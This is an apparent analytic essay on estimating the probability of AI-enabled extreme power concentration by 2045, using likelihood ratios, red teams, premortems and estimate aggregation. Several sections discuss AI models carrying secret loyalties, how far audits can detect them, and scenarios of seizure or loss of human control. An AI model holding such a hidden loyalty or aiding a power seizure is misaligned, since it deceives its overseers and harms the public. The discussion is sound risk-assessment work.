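The result that best supports the worried reader comes from *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026). The test gives a model a fixed research problem and lets it design experiments, which a separate coding agent runs. On eight such tasks, the best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with about every fourteen months before then.

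One result in the same study supports the doubter. When Sherburn measured the models' final performance instead of how efficiently they reached it, progress had not sped up. Final performance was still doubling only every 14.6 months.

The models did worse on other tests. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch AI gave six of them eleven tasks from its own work, with about the context a new employee would get. None could reliably meet Epoch's standards, and they were weak at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results, which is roughly what TasteVal measures. The most likely explanation for the difference is that TasteVal sets a problem with a score to improve, while much of Epoch's work has no such score. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI also asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. One achieved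 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%.

Models are also poor at choosing what to work on, a part of research that TasteVal leaves out. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better and compared their answers with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for chance.

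So by late 2026 AI could beat experts at one part of research but still failed at others. The illustrative figure is 45% for both seizure and dependence, because most histories that reach either outcome by 2045 need AI to improve quickly, and an observer would probably see some sign of that by now. The figure is 20% for "spread", where slow progress is one of the main reasons that power stays where it is. It is no lower than that because AI might improve quickly and still reach everyone. A doubter could reasonably object that partial success, with humans still choosing the problems, is exactly what slow progress would look like in 2026.

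### Striking items that hardly separate the outcomes

Anthropic's filing to go public in October 2026 seems like it should be strong evidence. Fortune describes the arrangement in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026). A trust elects most of the board, and a single share, held through a company of the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Seven people is far below the limit of one hundred in the definition of extreme concentration.

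However, founders controlled other big technology companies long before this, when power was as widely spread as it is now. Control of a company is also very different from control of when armies fight or who governs. Ownership is the main route to dependence, so that cell gets 60%, and the others get 50%. The ratio for extreme concentration is 1.10, which would move a probability of 5% to about 5.5%.

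In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from the evaluation group METR employee-like access and could not veto their reports. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations. Outside evaluators make it riskier for anyone in those companies to build a secret loyalty into a model, which is some evidence against extreme concentration. But they are there with the companies' permission, so they don't count as an effective check. Companies could make such agreements sincerely, or make them and later end them, so this evidence is weak (0.90).

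Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections. The law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on AI (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, November 2026). Transformer judged strong AI legislation much more likely than before, though President Trump would still have to sign it (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, November 2026). Voters replacing a majority is a good sign that checks work today, but the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and Americans will elect nine more Congresses before the end of 2045. The ratio is 0.91.

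Together, these three items barely change the result, because 1.10 × 0.90 × 0.91 is about 0.90. They could take up a third of the argument in many conversations about AI and power, but they deserve much less.

### One fact, several columns

The lag of open-weight models gets a single column, although several publications describe it. Barry and Mantell and Stewart report the same Epoch AI calculation. AISI and Raschka made their own measurements, but of largely the same thing, how quickly other developers catch up with the leaders. If the first measurement shows a lag of a few months, the next probably will too, whatever happens by 2045.

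An analyst who gave Raschka, Epoch AI and AISI a column each, with the same figures in all three, would turn a ratio of 1.5 to 1 in favour of extreme concentration into 0.85 to 1, slightly against it. A worried analyst could make the opposite mistake by giving Mythos, Google's early release to partners and the cryptography findings separate columns, which would raise the ratio to 2.5 to 1. An honest analyst could reach either result just by being more thorough about the evidence they find interesting.

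Overlap between different columns is harder to spot. GLM-5.3 appears in the first column as a sign that rivals catch up and in the second as the end of a period of exclusive access. In the second column, the assessor should therefore estimate how probable withholding is *given* that rivals are a few months behind, without counting their arrival again as a reason to relax. The evaluators and the withheld models may also share a cause, since companies that have just built a dangerous hacking tool have a reason both to withhold it and to invite outside evaluators. Once the assessor has counted the withholding, the evaluators' arrival is less surprising under every outcome, which is another reason to keep the figures in the evaluators' column close together.

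### Two readers and the same 1.5 to 1

Suppose a doubter starts with a 5% probability of extreme concentration and a worried reader with 40%. Both accept every figure in the matrix and the same shares within each side. The doubter's odds are 1 to 19 and the worried reader's 2 to 3, and each multiplies by 1.5:

- doubter: 1.5 to 19, or about 7%
- worried reader: 3 to 3, or 50%

The full calculation, outcome by outcome, looks like this:

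| Outcome | Doubter before | Doubter after | Worried reader before | Worried reader after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 47.5% | 36.2% | 30% | 19.5% |
| Concentrated but checked | 38% | 43.4% | 24% | 23.4% |
| Seizure | 2.5% | 3.9% | 20% | 26.7% |
| Dependence | 2.5% | 3.4% | 20% | 23.3% |
| No human control | 9.5% | 13.0% | 6% | 7.0% |
| **Extreme concentration** | **5%** | **7.3%** | **40%** | **50.0%** |

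The two readers now agree about everything that happened in 2026, yet the gap between their probabilities has grown from 35 to 43 percentage points. Neither has made a mistake. Both multiplied their odds by the same number, so the worried reader's odds are still about 12.7 times the doubter's. As long as they agree on the ratios, shared evidence can't change that factor. It can only push both readers so close to 0% or 100% that the difference stops mattering.

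To move from 5% to even odds, the doubter would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19 to 1. The 2026 evidence has a ratio of 1.5, which leaves a factor of about 12.7, or more than six further bundles of the same strength. Each bundle would have to be independent of the others, which seems hard to achieve given the problems with three measurements of one lag.

This largely explains why the dispute persists. Three of the six columns favour extreme concentration and three count against it, so either side can always find true and recent examples, but these examples are too weak to settle it. Most of the disagreement comes from the starting estimates of 5% and 40%, which people seldom defend or even state. The evidence about Anthropic's shares changes the odds by a factor of only 1.10, while the odds implied by the two starting estimates differ by a factor of 12.7.

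Both camps are likely to overlook the doubter's biggest change. "Spread" loses 11 points, mostly to "concentrated but checked" and "no human control". A doubter who considered only dictatorship and business as usual would miss that the evidence makes business as usual less likely without making dictatorship likely.

### How much a clean audit should reassure

None of the six columns records whether anyone has found a secret loyalty. An assessor might want to add a column for this, and would need to consider what a search could have found.

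Suppose an audit catches a secret loyalty 30% of the time and never gives a false alarm. It will come back clean 70% of the time if there is a secret loyalty and every time if there is none, so the likelihood ratio of a clean audit is 0.70 / 1.00 = 0.7. Somebody who thought there was a 10% chance of a secret loyalty should lower that estimate only slightly after a clean audit, to about 7.2%.

If an audit has any power to detect a plot, a clean result should lower the reader's probability that one exists, although believers sometimes treat it as a sign of how well the plotters have hidden their work. The reader's starting probability of 10% has to be the average of what they will believe after the audit. There is a 3% chance that the audit finds something and the probability rises to 100%, and a 97% chance that it finds nothing. If finding nothing also raised the probability, the reader should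 have started above 10%.

A better audit would help a great deal. Forethought recommends that auditors examine the training data and code as well as the finished model. If that raised the catch rate to 90%, a clean result would have a ratio of 0.1 and would lower the 10% probability to about 1.1%. Five clean results from independent audits with a 30% catch rate would lower it to 1.8%. But if all five auditors use the same method, the others will probably miss any loyalty that the first one missed, so their results would add almost nothing.

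Some reports may look like clean audits for secret loyalties even though they didn't cover that question. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, using five tasks and access over ten business days, to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR states that the summary doesn't assess whether the model has particular alignment properties. METR's silence about secret loyalties has a ratio of 1, because it would have been equally silent whether or not the model had them.

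METR also discloses that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it. The arrangement isn't sinister, and METR deserves credit for disclosing it. But the strength of a published clean audit as evidence depends on the chance that a bad finding would be published, as well as the chance that the auditors would make one. If an audit catches 30% of loyalties but only half of those findings would be published, the published clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.85 instead of 0.7.

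Even a real audit is weaker evidence about 2045 than about the model being audited. People could seize power without a secret loyalty, or build one into a system that doesn't exist yet. Suppose that today's systems already contain a secret loyalty in 20% of the futures that end in seizure and in 2% of the others. A clean audit then has a probability of 0.94 under seizure and 0.994 otherwise, a ratio of about 0.95. Adding this column to the matrix would hardly change the assessment, so doubters shouldn't present the clean audit as a rebuttal, and worried readers don't need to explain it away.

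### Taking one item out

Since every figure is a guess, the assessor should find out which ones affect the result. The simplest check is to remove one column at a time and repeat the calculation.

| Change to the matrix | Ratio for extreme concentration | Doubter, from 5% | Worried reader, from 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 7% | 50% |
| Remove Anthropic's voting structure | 1.4 | 7% | 48% |
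| Remove the elections | 1.6 | 8% | 52% |
| Remove the outside evaluators | 1.7 | 8% | 53% |
| Remove the open-weight lag | 2.0 | 10% | 57% |
| Remove the withheld models and findings | 1.1 | 6% | 43% |
| Remove the evidence on AI research | 0.86 | 4% | 36% |
| Reverse the evidence on AI research | 0.48 | 2% | 24% |

For the last line, the research column has 45% for both "spread" and "concentrated but checked", 25% for both seizure and dependence, and an unchanged 40% for "no human control". Someone might choose these values if they think Epoch AI's tests are better evidence about real research than TasteVal is.

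The direction of the result depends on this one column. The evidence of 2026 makes extreme concentration somewhat more likely if the column is included and slightly less likely if it is left out. A report that gave only the 1.5 would hide this. The assessor should say that the evidence leans towards extreme concentration *if* the TasteVal trend is a better guide to AI research than the flat trend in final performance, and then spend any remaining time on that question, which experiments can answer.

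The shares within each side have a smaller effect. A reader who puts all the remaining probability on "spread" gets a ratio of 1.9, and one who puts it all on "concentrated but checked" gets 1.3. Two people can agree on every cell and still get different totals, so each should write down their shares next to the matrix.

No single change in the table makes the two readers agree. Even if each makes the change that moves them closest to the other's view, the doubter's estimate stays at or below 10% and the worried reader's stays at or above 24%.

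## Challenging the draft with assumption checks, devil's advocates, red teams and premortems

Someone who has just filled thirty cells with guesses will struggle to spot the poor ones. The draft on AI and power left the doubter at about 7% and the worried reader at 50%. Other people should look for errors in those figures before anyone relies on them. Intelligence agencies teach several ways to do this, which differ mainly in who challenges the draft and who has to respond.

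| Method | Who takes part | What they receive | What they produce | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions check | The drafting team, ideally with an outsider | The conclusion in a sentence or two | A list of everything that must be true for it to hold | The author |
| Consider the opposite | One analyst | A study and their own rating of it | The rating they would have given if it had found the reverse | The same analyst |
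| Devil's advocate | One person, whatever they believe | The draft and all the evidence, including what the author set aside | The best case for the opposite conclusion | The author |
| Team A/Team B | Two teams with rival views, and a jury | The same evidence | Two papers and a debate | Each team answers the other |
| Red team | A separate group | The draft, or the situation as an adversary sees it | Objections, or decisions written as the adversary | Whoever commissioned the work |
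| Premortem | Everyone on the team | The draft, and the "news" that it proved wrong | Private lists of reasons, then a shared one | The team's leader |

The US Army's *Red Team Handbook* (University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, 2012) splits devil's advocacy into two steps. The advocate first tries to prove the opposite of the stated belief, starting with the evidence the author had, especially any the author ignored, and then looking for more. The advocate then attacks the original case by looking for faulty reasons, missing reasons and unstated assumptions.

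In Team A/Team B, each team writes the strongest paper it can for its own view and lists the information that would strengthen its case. The teams then debate in front of a jury of their peers, who question both teams and recommend what to research next but don't have to pick a winner.

The handbook also deals with authors who thank their critics and change nothing, a problem that ruins many reviews. An army red team normally makes quiet suggestions to the planning staff. If the staff dismiss a point that could decide whether the mission succeeds, the red team tells them the commander will have to settle it. An assessment of AI and power needs someone in the commander's place who didn't write the draft, such as an editor or a funder. The author should answer each objection in writing, and this person should decide whether the answer is good enough.

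### Assigned critics and real ones

Most of the evidence on devil's advocates comes from small groups, usually of students, who work on a business case while researchers judge their recommendations. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) report that Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found better judgments among people exposed to a devil's advocate than among people who weren't. Those studies usually compared the method with unchallenged advice from an expert. Schweiger and colleagues (1986) found that groups with a devil's advocate also made better recommendations than groups that talked until they reached consensus, but the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more eager to keep working together.

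Some researchers prefer dialectical inquiry, which is similar to Team A/Team B. One side presents a plan and the other builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions. Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, found that groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and chose a better recommendation than groups using dialectical inquiry or an expert. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies from fifty years of research. The experiments favoured devil's advocacy, while the case and field studies supported dialectical inquiry. The experiments deserve more weight because case studies rarely have a control group, though the field studies did involve managers making real decisions.

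A devil's advocate has also helped groups whose members each knew something the others didn't. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) found that such groups made better decisions with an advocate than after free discussion. The groups with an advocate also had more personal friction, which could make their decisions harder to carry out.

Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, rated the evidence for devil's advocacy as moderate to strong. But it rated the competing-hypotheses matrix just as highly, so the individual experiments are a better guide.

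All of this evidence is about the quality of a recommendation, which researchers can judge immediately. It doesn't show that a devil's advocate makes a forecast about 2045 more accurate.

An assigned critic also has a weakness, because everyone knows they were asked to object. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared real dissenters with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to hold the view they argued for, one known to hold the opposite view, and one whose view the group didn't know. People facing a real dissenter came up with more and better solutions than people facing any of the advocates. This was true even when the advocate was known to believe what they argued, which suggests that sincerity isn't enough once the objection looks like part of a procedure. An earlier experiment pointed to a worse problem, because people facing a devil's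 advocate mostly thought of new support for their original view.

In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009), groups of three divided money between two options over several rounds. Some groups had a devil's advocate, and some had members who initially disagreed. Groups with both were less inclined to keep putting money into a losing option. This is useful evidence about stubbornness but not about accuracy, because giving up on a losing course is not always right.

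The findings are compatible. A devil's advocate usually does better than no dissent, and a person who really disagrees does better still. If five people who all expect extreme concentration appoint one of themselves to play the doubter, they may get a few useful objections, or they may just become surer of themselves. They would do better to give the role to somebody who thinks they are wrong. However, De Dreu and Weingart note that the benefit of starting out in disagreement disappears quickly when the conflict becomes intense.

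### Team B, and how little is known about red teams

None of these experiments tests a standing red team, meaning a permanent group whose job is to find fault with its own organisation. Members of such a group may harm their careers or be left out of meetings, risks that students in a single exercise don't face. The University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies states that red teams have "demonstrated value", but it supports this only with the experience of its users, whose reports have led it to revise the handbook nearly every year since 2006. Those reports can identify a checklist that is useless in the field, but they can't establish whether commanders with a red team make better decisions than commanders without one.

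A 1976 review of CIA estimates shows how outside challenge can go wrong. Critics thought the CIA was understating Soviet strength, and its director, George H. W. Bush, let outside experts review the same intelligence. The best known of their three panels, led by the historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet aims. Its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives*, states that the organisers chose members known to take a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did.

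Parts of the criticism were fair. American analysts had underestimated the growth of the Soviet missile force in the 1960s, and they sometimes assumed that Soviet leaders thought as they did. But Team B, as people called the outsiders, made its own errors, all of which fit what its members already believed. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice the real number. It also found no sign that the Soviet navy had deployed a way to detect submarines without using sound, but suggested that the navy might have deployed one anyway, treating the lack of evidence as a sign of concealment.

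The mistake was to recruit only hawks. Outsiders are independent of the organisation they review, but they still bring their own opinions, and a group of hawks was unlikely to find the estimates too alarming. The 2005 commission on Iraq's weapons, which the handbook quotes, asked for contrarian groups that do more than "take a harder line". A red team for the draft on AI and power should therefore include people who think its estimate is too low and people who think it is too high.

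### Considering the opposite

The easiest of these methods, which an analyst can use alone, is to ask whether they would have judged a piece of evidence the same way if it had pointed to the opposite conclusion. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, tested this by giving supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one finding that it deterred murder and the other finding that it didn't. People tended to think the study on their own side was better, and reading both left the two camps further apart. Asking them to be as objective and unbiased as possible made no difference. The bias went away in another group, who had to ask themselves this question at each step as they judged the studies.

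This experiment comes closest to the case of two readers who see the same news about AI and each become surer of their own view. It measured how evenly people weighed evidence about the death penalty, not whether their conclusions were right. But analysts need to weigh evidence evenly when they fill in the matrix, particularly in the decisive column on AI research.

The worried reader relies there on the TasteVal result. If the human experts had beaten the model by the same margin, would that reader have pointed out that eight tasks is very few, and that the confidence interval almost includes a tie? The doubter relies on Epoch AI's tests, in which the models did badly. If the models had passed, would the doubter have complained that Epoch both chose the tasks and judged the results? Each reader should discount the real result as much as they would have discounted the reversed one.

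### What a premortem changes

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the premortem for project teams. Collins describes the steps in *The premortem*. The leader briefs everyone on the plan, then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each person works alone to write down every reason they can think of for the failure, including reasons they would normally keep to themselves out of politeness. They take turns reading out one reason at a time, starting with the leader, until they have recorded them all. The leader then goes through the list and repairs the plan.

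The best-established effect of a premortem is that it lowers confidence in a plan. Collins reports that Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 students to assess a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic, using one of five methods. A premortem lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) also found a drop in confidence, among 53 students assessing a plan for a computer security breach. A second small experiment found no difference between people working alone and in groups.

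Lowering people's confidence helps only if they were too confident to begin with. Project managers probably are, but this is less clear for readers of the draft on AI and power, because a doubter whose estimate is 7% moves towards 50% on losing confidence, while a worried reader is already at 50%. A premortem that only imagines a takeover nobody foresaw will raise almost everyone's estimate, whatever the evidence.

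The effect of premortems on ideas is less certain than the technique's reputation suggests. Klein, in *Performing a Project Premortem* (Harvard Business Review, 2007), cites a 1989 experiment as showing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. Collins points out that the experiment found people gave about 30% more reasons, and did not assess the quality of those reasons. Peabody, in *Improving Planning* (2017), compared a premortem with simply imagining the worst case and found no significant difference in the number of reasons that 72 people produced.

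Better evidence comes from a study by Gallop and Bischoff (2016), again as Collins reports it. They gave 101 experienced managers and engineers a plan for adding a new fuse to a torpedo, based on a real project. Teams that ran a premortem found more risks that were both original and plausible than teams that brainstormed. The premortem teams were also more likely to find the serious problems that the original planners had missed.

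That experiment is one of the two in this research that come closest to measuring accuracy. In the other, also by Peabody, teams of army cadets made fewer errors in field exercises after a premortem than after a standard military review. Both experiments involved plans that people could carry out or compare with history within a short time, and neither shows that a premortem makes probability estimates more accurate.

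Premortems can reduce overconfidence, but they can also lead people to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck, more than on their own skill or effort. Gandhi (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, reports this effect in four studies with 2,345 people, who were predicting sports results, setting health goals or solving anagrams. Those who did a premortem also did no more than anyone else to improve their results. So when a team imagines that its assessment was wrong, each member should have to name at least one mistake the team itself made.

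### Ten assumptions behind the estimate

For an assumptions check, the team writes down the conclusion, lists what has to be true for it to hold, and asks why anyone believes each item and what would follow if it were false. The two conclusions to check here are the worried reader's 50% and the doubter's 7%. In the table, an assumption "overturns" a conclusion if dropping it would probably move that reader's estimate past 25%. Another team might judge some of the assumptions differently.

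| Whose conclusion | Assumption | Does losing it overturn the conclusion? |
|---|---|---|
| Worried reader | AI will do most AI research well before 2045, so a small lead can become a huge one | **Yes** |
| Worried reader | AI can replace the soldiers, officials and workers who might refuse to help | **Yes** |
| Worried reader | Whoever controls the leading country or company can go on to control the world | **Yes** |
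| Worried reader | A secret loyalty could get past the auditors | No, because openly loyal systems might be enough |
| Worried reader | Most people won't see what is happening in time | No, because they might see it and still lose |
| Doubter | A lead of a few months will never be worth much more than it is now | **Yes** |
| Doubter | History is a fair guide, and nobody has ever ruled the world | **Yes** |
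| Doubter | Rival states, some with nuclear weapons, can refuse to obey | No, because courts, voters and rival companies might still hold |
| Doubter | Armies and ministries will adopt AI slowly | No, because they could adopt it quickly and keep it under lawful control |
| Doubter | People with power today will fight to keep it | No, because rival states could still block a takeover |

The worried reader has more assumptions that matter because that case fails if any one of its steps does. The doubter's case relies on a series of barriers to power concentration, so if one fails, the next may still hold.

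If extreme concentration needs all three of the marked assumptions in the chain, its probability can't be higher than the chance that all three are true. To justify 50%, the worried reader has to give them an average of about 79%, judging each one as if the earlier ones were true (0.79 × 0.79 × 0.79 is about 0.49). A reader who gives them 41% each can't go above 7%. The two readers therefore disagree about whether three claims are likely or slightly unlikely, which seems easier to discuss than 50% against 7%.

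Doubters also need to check whether one event could remove several safeguards at once. If automated research turned a lead of months into an enormous advantage, rival companies could no longer catch up, courts would have less time to act, and nuclear weapons might stop deterring anyone. The doubters' conclusion therefore fails if their assumption about leads is wrong, but survives if only the one about nuclear weapons is.

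The doubter's second marked assumption supports the starting figure of 5%. A doubter who stopped using history as a guide and started from 20% would end at about 27% on the same evidence.

Both lists begin with what is really the same question, whether AI research will speed up so much that small leads become large.

### Two premortems for 2045

To avoid pushing the estimate one way, the team should run the exercise twice, with half its members starting on each version. In one, it is the end of 2045, power is still spread out or at least checked, and the alarm was wrong. 80,000 Hours lists several ways this could happen, and members of the team might add others:

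- AI became superb at problems with a score and stayed mediocre at choosing which problems to work on, so no developer's lead ever grew.
- Running models for longer turned out to matter more than expensive training, and dozens of companies could afford to compete at the top.
- People who might have seized power didn't trust their own AI systems to stay loyal.
- The team had recruited mainly among people who work on the problem, and never asked why so many forecasters outside the field disagreed.
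- The warning worked. Governments took fright in the 2020s and insisted on independent audits and divided control of military AI.

The last reason means that a sound estimate can look like a false alarm. To allow for this, the team should record now both what it expects overall and what it expects if governments do nothing new.

In the other version, the team imagines that it is the end of 2045, a few dozen people make all the important decisions, and the reassurance was wrong. The team could begin from a fictional story by 80,000 Hours in which nobody stages a coup. The US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a council of officials and company executives. One company supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers, and slants them in its own favour. By 2035 its executives could seize control openly, but they don't need to.

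A doubter who takes that seriously might write that the warning signs were all lawful, that each step looked like a sensible response to an emergency, and that elections continued but decisions came too fast for voters to influence. Another member might write that the public lag between open and closed models stayed at three months while the private lag grew to two years. The team's mistake could be that it saw that courts, evaluators and elections were in place but never asked whether they could still block anything.

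The team shouldn't raise a probability just because the reasons on the list are vivid or numerous. Each reason should lead to a change in the matrix, an observable sign to watch for, or a written explanation of why it changes nothing. For example, the point about private lags gives the team grounds to trust the open-weight column less.

The handbook's "What If?" analysis can help identify signs to watch for. It also starts by assuming that an unlikely event has happened, but the analyst then works backwards, stating what must have occurred at each stage. In a scenario where a few dozen people run the world, one stage might be the day the last rival supplier lost access to the army's systems.

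### Recruiting people who disagree

If real dissent works better than the assigned kind, the obvious step is an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes one from April and May 2023, with eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who weren't. The worried group were specialists, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests. They discussed whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, a question that only partly overlaps with power concentration.

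The sceptics and the worried participants read, talked and made forecasts for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. Hardly anyone changed their forecast much. Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of this, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well by the end. The worried group's median forecast went from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' from 0.10% to 0.12%, and many participants gave reasons other than the discussions for changing their minds. The worried group's median odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end.

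The exercise was more useful for finding out what the participants disagreed about. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would shift their views of 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But the institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. The near-term economic effects of AI, though much debated, did not seem to matter much to either side.

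The groups' views were much closer about the distant future. The worried group gave a 40% chance to a range of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping events. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

That matters for the draft because all five outcomes describe the end of 2045. A doubter who gives 7% may think this will never happen, or only that it won't happen so soon, and the two views call for different arguments. The team should ask both readers for a second estimate with a much later date, such as 2150.

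An adversarial collaboration can be useful even if the participants' estimates don't change. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, among scholars who had worked with their opponents, about 34% described a change of belief and 24% described none. Another 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated, often because both theories had become more precise. Those scholars could test their disputes with experiments. Nobody can do that for a scenario set in 2045, so an assessor should expect less change and plan for a list of disputed questions rather than an agreed figure.

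For AI and power, the team needs at least one person who expects power to pass to AI systems themselves, because that person will object to both the worried reader and the doubter. Each participant should summarize an opponent's case, revising the summary until the opponent accepts it, and should state before the discussion what evidence would change their estimate. The handbook suggests making analysts argue for the side they don't normally support. That is a good way to learn the other case, but given Nemeth and colleagues' results, it shouldn't be treated as real dissent.

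### Attacking the safeguards without writing the plan

Unlike most assessments, this one could do harm by being thorough, because a detailed account of how a small group might take power could also help a group that wants to. 80,000 Hours warns that work on the problem could backfire by giving ambitious people ideas, by provoking those who would gain from concentrated power to oppose safeguards, or by starting a scramble in which people grab power because they expect others to. Partly for this reason, it advises most people to keep the risk in mind for now rather than work on it directly.

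The handbook's usual instructions for a red team are to write the adversary's memos and decisions in the first person, without caveats. That is sensible for anticipating a foreign general's next move, but for AI-driven power concentration it would produce a coup plan written by experts.

A red team can find most of the same weaknesses by starting from the safeguards and asking what each one depends on, who could switch it off, and who would notice. For example, it is useful to find that an audit depends on access the company can withdraw, and a plotter inside the company would already know this. The team doesn't need to write down a sequence of steps, name the officials who would have to be deceived, or describe how to hide a loyalty from a particular test. 80,000 Hours similarly prefers work on audits and transparency, which is hard to misuse, to detailed descriptions of the threat.

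The team should also test each safeguard against more than one possible culprit. Closer government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for an executive to take power, but 80,000 Hours points out that the same oversight could make it easier for an official.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who used premortems in government, held them quietly in a trusted group and kept no written record, because a leak to the press or Congress could have undermined the strategy they were testing. That may have been right for them, but it means outsiders cannot inspect the reasoning. Secrecy would also help an author who wanted to claim that the best evidence was too dangerous to show.

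A reasonable compromise is to publish the matrix, the assumptions and the replies to objections, and to send any finding that might help an attacker only to the people who can fix the weakness. At least one committed doubter should read the withheld part. The public version should give the estimate both with and without that part, so that readers who don't trust the authors can use the figure that leaves it out.

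## Putting probabilities on the hypotheses and combining several people's estimates

So far, two imaginary readers have supplied all the probabilities. A real team would ask at least six people, and how it collects and combines their answers can change the result more than all the evidence in the matrix did.

### Collecting the estimates

People should make their first estimates alone. If the most senior person opens a meeting by saying "30%", the others will find it awkward to say 3%, and the team may end up counting one opinion six times. It is safer for each person to work from the same definitions and matrix, and to send their estimates to someone who isn't estimating.

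Contributors should also write their reasons before their numbers, using a few lines to explain what makes each outcome likely and what could prevent it. Somebody who starts by writing 30% may spend the rest of the time defending it. This order is an untested precaution, but it takes little extra effort, and the other contributors will need the reasons later.

Everyone then sees all the estimates and reasons without names, the group discusses the largest differences, and each person revises in private. This is close to the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions over several anonymous rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used that method with 272 experts, who saw charts of one another's ratings and the comments behind them before revising their own. Comparing estimates and reasons can clear up false disagreements.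 For example, someone who took "extreme concentration" to mean a few very rich companies may notice that others meant something else.

The team should keep the first estimates as well as the revised ones. If six people's estimates range from 3% to 60% at first and from 15% to 25% after revision, they may have learned from one another or grown tired of disagreeing. The reasons they give for their revised estimates should help the team tell which.

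### When the parts add up to more than the whole

The unpacking effect, in which splitting a possibility into parts raises the total probability people assign to it, can be very large. In two experiments with undergraduates, published in 2005, Mandel compared forecasts of a terrorist attack with separate forecasts of an attack by Al Qaeda and an attack by anyone else. On average, the two parts added up to 2.4 times the whole. They can legitimately add up to more than the whole, because both kinds of attack could happen. But even if the two always happened together, the parts would add up to only twice the whole.

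Intelligence analysts make the same mistake. In the trial with the four tribes, Mandel and colleagues asked analysts for the probability that the prisoner belonged to each tribe. Each analyst's four answers should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 154% in the control group and 177% among analysts using the matrix. The analysts gave the four numbers one after another, which should have made the problem easy to spot.

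The analysts did much better with only two possibilities. Two of the tribes were friendly and two were hostile, and when the analysts judged only whether the prisoner was friendly or hostile, their probabilities added up to 98% in the control group and 95% in the other group. The usual explanation is that people judge how likely something is by the supporting evidence that comes to mind, and a specific description brings more evidence to mind than a general one.

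Splitting power concentration into a long list of routes can inflate the estimate of its total probability. Suppose a reader gives extreme concentration a 10% chance, and is then asked separately about a coup by a president, a coup by a company, a secret loyalty, a monopoly that outgrows the world economy, and an emergency government that never steps down. Each might seem to have about a 5% chance, which adds up to 25%. The routes also overlap, since a company might use a secret loyalty to stage its coup, so adding them up counts some futures twice.

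When the figures don't match, the 25% may be too high, or the 10% may be too low because the reader forgot some of the routes. A good way to find out is to ask first for the probability of extreme concentration as against everything else, and only then for the probability of each route. If the answers still don't match, the reader should decide which to change.

In the same way, doubters can overestimate the chance that a takeover would be stopped. Someone who considers courts, voters, rival companies, foreign governments and disobedient soldiers one by one, and gives each a good chance of stopping it, may become too confident, particularly if a single event could disable several of these safeguards.

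### Making the numbers add up

If somebody can't or won't fix their own estimates, the team can coherentise them, which means adjusting the probabilities as little as possible so that they obey the rules of probability.

Suppose a person gives four exclusive and exhaustive outcomes probabilities of 50%, 20%, 25% and 30%, which add up to 125%. Subtracting a quarter of the 25-point excess, 6.25 points, from each estimate gives 43.75%, 13.75%, 18.75% and 23.75%. This is the smallest adjustment that makes the estimates add up to 100%, measured by straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the four squared changes. Here that distance is 12.5 points.

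A simpler method is to divide each estimate by the total. Here that gives 40%, 16%, 20% and 24%, a distance of 13.3 points from the original estimates. Mandel and colleagues found that division would have made their analysts' answers slightly more accurate than the smallest adjustment did, but they tested both methods on only one problem.

The choice matters more when some of the probabilities are small, as they often are for AI and power. Here is what happens to one invented set of estimates:

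| Outcome | Original estimate | Smallest adjustment | Division by the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 60% | 54.25% | 48% |
| Concentrated but checked | 45% | 39.25% | 36% |
| Seizure | 10% | 4.25% | 8% |
| Dependence | 8% | 2.25% | 6.4% |
| No human control | 2% | 0% | 1.6% |
| **Extreme concentration** | **18%** | **6.5%** | **14.4%** |

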